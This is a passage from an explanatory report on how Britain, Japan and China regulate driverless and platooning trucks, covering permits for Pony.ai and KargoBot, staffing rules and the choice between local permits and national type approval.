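Pony.ai has approached governments and several European ports, and plans to launch its trucks in Europe and the Middle East within two years. Ports are a sensible place to start because a truck that stays inside one needs no agreement between countries. But platoons are much less useful there, because most of the wage saving comes from long trips.

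### Who is in charge of a British follower?

Britain sets no minimum gap in metres. The Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road and at least four on a wet one. A driver who follows more closely doesn't automatically break the law, but a court can take the advice into account when deciding whether the driving was careless. HelmUK's trucks followed at 0.8 seconds, less than half the recommended minimum.

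Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in case they need to step in immediately. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, remains responsible for how the vehicle drives.

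The Act distinguishes self-driving with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control, from self-driving without one, which a licensed operator must oversee. The driver of a platoon's lead truck isn't in the following trucks and so can't be their user-in-charge. Each follower with nobody aboard would therefore need authorisation to travel without a user-in-charge, as a driverless truck travelling alone would, and the carrier would need a licensed operator.

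This treats the lead driver as irrelevant to the followers' legal status, which is awkward for developers who present that driver as a safety advantage. A lead driver who watches the followers on a screen and can brake them at once is monitoring them in order to intervene, so the followers may not count as self-driving. They fit the Act better if the lead driver only drives the first truck. A follower that mainly acts on commands from the lead truck may also fail to qualify, because the Act requires the vehicle's own equipment to control it.

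The government planned to start pilots of driverless services in spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but the pilot permits cover passenger services such as taxis and buses. Until the full system is in force, developers can test trucks under the existing rules if a person is ready to take control. That person may be outside the vehicle, but one lead driver could hardly be ready to take control of five following trucks at once.

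### Why Japan moved to single trucks

In February 2021, Japan tested a platoon of three heavy trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, with staff but no drivers in the two following trucks. The trucks covered about 15 kilometres at 80 km/h, about 9 metres apart. The government had hoped that companies would run such platoons between Tokyo and Osaka from the 2022 financial year. They did not, and the government's next programme concentrated on trucks that drive alone.

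Japanese law sets no fixed gap for trucks but requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. The larger obstacle was the requirement for a driver in each truck. Since April 2023, companies have been able to apply to run Level 4 vehicles without one. The transport ministry approves the vehicle's automated system, and each prefecture's public safety commission permits the operation. The company must appoint a supervisor, who can work remotely.

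Single driverless trucks fit Japan's system more easily than platoons do, because the legal test is whether each vehicle can drive itself, with or without a leader. They also do more to ease the driver shortage that worries the government, since a platoon still needs someone to make the trip. Japan has limited truck drivers' overtime to 960 hours a year since April 2024, which makes long overnight trips harder to staff.

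Another difficulty was that a car joining the expressway can't safely enter a 9-metre gap between trucks, and a wider gap would reduce the benefit of platooning. A single truck avoids this problem and doesn't need yards where platoons can form.

In March 2025 the authorities began giving automated vehicles priority in one lane of the Shin-Tomei on weekday nights, over about 100 kilometres between Numazu and Hamamatsu. Roadside equipment can warn the trucks of merging vehicles and hazards ahead. The trucks in these tests had drivers aboard. The equipment gives a truck some of the information that a follower in a platoon would get from its leader, but the road operator has to pay for it on every stretch where trucks will use it, whereas a platoon's lead driver travels with the platoon.

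### Beijing's three stages

China has moved in stages towards platoons with nobody in the following trucks, by changing who must be on board. Beijing published rules for platoons of heavy trucks in May 2024. The rules set out a route to both testing and commercial service, according to Gasgoo's *KargoBot allowed to conduct L4 autonomous truck platooning tests in Beijing* (2024). To get a permit, KargoBot had to show that its trucks could hold a platoon together, drive properly and respond to emergencies.

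Pony.ai announced its own permit on the same day, 23 May. It already had a platooning licence from Guangzhou, issued in November 2023. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai granted to conduct autonomous truck platoon testing in Beijing* (2024) reports that up to five trucks could follow each leader, but every truck had to carry a safety operator. Later policies would allow the following trucks to run with empty driver's seats, and eventually with empty cabs.

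The second stage came eight months later, on 13 January 2025, when Pony.ai announced that its following trucks could run with nobody in the driver's seat. KargoBot received an equivalent permit within days, according to *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing* (Gabriella, 2025), published on 16 January. KargoBot's following trucks had to keep safety staff aboard.

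| Announced | Company | Roads | Lead truck | Each follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2024 | Pony.ai | Routes including the Beijing–Tianjin–Tanggu Expressway | Safety operator | Safety operator |
| 23 May 2024 | KargoBot | Public roads in Beijing | Safety operator, if the same conditions applied | Safety operator, if the same conditions applied |
| 13 January 2025 | Pony.ai | Beijing–Tianjin–Tanggu Expressway | Driver | Empty driver's seat, with reports unclear on whether staff sat elsewhere |
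| January 2025 | KargoBot | Sections including parts of the Beijing–Taipei and Daxing Airport expressways | Driver | Empty driver's seat, safety staff aboard |
| 2026 | Pony.ai | Two expressways between Beijing and Tianjin | Safety operator | No driver |

KargoBot's January permit did not let the company save on labour, but it gave the city useful evidence, because the software had to drive without anyone at the wheel who could correct its mistakes unnoticed.

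The last stage is the hardest to document. Pony.ai's 2026 announcement describes following trucks with no driver, but this may not mean their cabs are empty. KargoBot says its commercial platoons are truly driverless, but its main routes are in and around Inner Mongolia, where Beijing's permits don't apply.

China's national policy has been more cautious. A Ministry of Transport guideline requires automated vehicles in transport services, including trucks, to carry at least one driver or safety inspector, according to a news item on Ximalaya. Fully automated taxis may run with remote supervision if the local government agrees, but the item mentions no such exception for trucks. Some local rules have since gone further. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in Jiangmen, where Pony.ai is placing trucks, rules in force since September 2026 allow paid freight services with nobody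 in the driver's seat.

Local authorities can also reduce the wage saving by requiring remote staff. Jiangmen wants at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. If this applied to a platoon with five driverless followers, the carrier would need two officers and the lead driver for six trucks. If officers and drivers earned the same, the wage saving would fall from 83% to 50%. Shanghai's new rules start with one remote officer per vehicle, which would leave no saving until the city allowed fewer officers per vehicle.

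Shanghai also requires companies to send somebody within 15 minutes to a driverless test vehicle that has broken down and can't continue. A company running single trucks needs staff waiting near the route to do this, but a lead driver could help meet the requirement by stopping with the platoon.

China is also considering a qualification for lead drivers, which no country in this section yet requires. In November 2025 the China Society of Automotive Engineers circulated a draft standard on the abilities a platoon's lead driver needs and how to assess them. Such industry standards are voluntary, but an authority can make one compulsory by writing it into a permit.

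### Crossing from Beijing into Tianjin

Beijing can't authorise tests on Tianjin's roads. Beijing's plan for its automated-driving pilot zone covers about 143 kilometres of expressways and fast urban roads, including only the Beijing section of any expressway that continues into another region. The June 2024 draft of the city's regulations on automated vehicles also applied only within Beijing, on roads its government had approved.

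The expressway from Beijing to the port area of Tianjin passes through a corner of Hebei province. A platoon with permission only from Beijing would have to stop at the city boundary or put its drivers back at the wheel. The authorities on both sides of the boundary have to accept the same trucks under compatible conditions for the trip to be unbroken. If Beijing allowed an empty driver's seat and Tianjin did not, the stricter rule would in effect govern the whole route.

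The draft regulations committed Beijing to work with Tianjin and Hebei on recognising one another's policies and aligning their standards. The final version took effect on 1 April 2025. Xinhua's *China strengthens support for autonomous driving technology as Beijing passes new regulations* (2025) reports that the regulations introduced annual inspections of automated vehicles, and penalties for testing without approval or failing to appoint qualified safety operators. Measures Beijing adopted in October 2025 deal with recognition between jurisdictions and require companies to test with safety officers before testing without them.

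In January 2025 Pony.ai called itself the only company licensed for tests between Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, according to Gasgoo. But Gabriella reports that KargoBot had received authorisation in those three regions and Inner Mongolia two months earlier. Both claims could be true if KargoBot held a separate licence for each region while Pony.ai's covered travel between them. The difference matters to carriers because separate licences may not let a loaded truck drive from one region into the next.

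Even a single district can grant permission. One district of Ordos issued KargoBot's first licence in Inner Mongolia in March 2024, according to Gasgoo's *DiDi-backed KargoBot receives Inner Mongolia's first road test license* (2024). KargoBot's 98-kilometre run to Baotou, the region's first such test between cities, came more than a year later. Chongqing issued its own rules for motorway tests in May 2026, and Xinjiang followed with region-wide rules in September. Pony.ai received permits to test automated vehicles in Changsha on 1 December 2026, according to Monika's *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (2026).

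### A permit for a route or approval for every truck

China is now adding national approval to its local permits. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The manufacturer must document how it manages safety, and independent testers then check the vehicle on a track, on the road and in simulation.

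A draft revision of China's traffic law, published in August 2026, would let a vehicle's automated system drive wherever conditions matched those it was designed for, once the vehicle had been registered and had passed a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. A carrier might then no longer need a new permit in each city, although the draft leaves many details to later rules. The manufacturer or importer would normally be responsible for traffic violations while the system was driving.

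A local permit lets the authority see how particular trucks handle the junctions, weather and traffic on a particular road. The authority can begin with a safety operator in every truck and stop the tests if something goes wrong. But the distances required are often short. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a vehicle design generally needs 15,000 kilometres of ordinary testing before its first tests with an empty driver's seat, and then 8,000 kilometres with the seat empty before it can carry people or goods in a demonstration. By the formula used earlier for crash records, 8,000 kilometres without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the vehicles crash less often than about once every 2,700 kilometres.

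Pingshan then requires each vehicle to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of driverless demonstration before it joins a driverless commercial pilot. A carrier with 100 trucks that chose the distance option would have to drive 100,000 kilometres in total, in addition to the design tests. Motorway tests also require at least 10 million yuan of insurance per vehicle. The district accepts experience from elsewhere in China for some pilots, so developers need not start again, but each extra truck still adds work.

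Type approval scales much better, because once a design has passed, the manufacturer can build more trucks to that design without repeating the tests. Testers can also create dangers that may never occur during a local trial, such as a failed brake sensor or a pedestrian on the motorway. They can't reproduce everything the trucks will meet over millions of kilometres, so the authority needs reports of crashes and faults after approval, and the power to withdraw approval.

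Platoons are hard to type-approve because much of their risk depends on how well the trucks' brakes and software match. Testers would have to examine pairs and longer lines, including trucks of different makes, with the link between the trucks working and with it cut. A fault that makes one follower brake slightly too hard might be harmless in a pair but dangerous for the last truck in a line of six.

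Testing a truck also can't determine how many trucks should be allowed in a platoon on a particular road. A platoon of six may suit a quiet coal road but be far too long near a port, where junctions are close together. A national authority could approve the truck and its radio link once, and let the authority that runs each road set the gap and the number of followers. Carriers could then buy one type of truck for the whole country, but they would still have to split a long platoon where the local limit was two.
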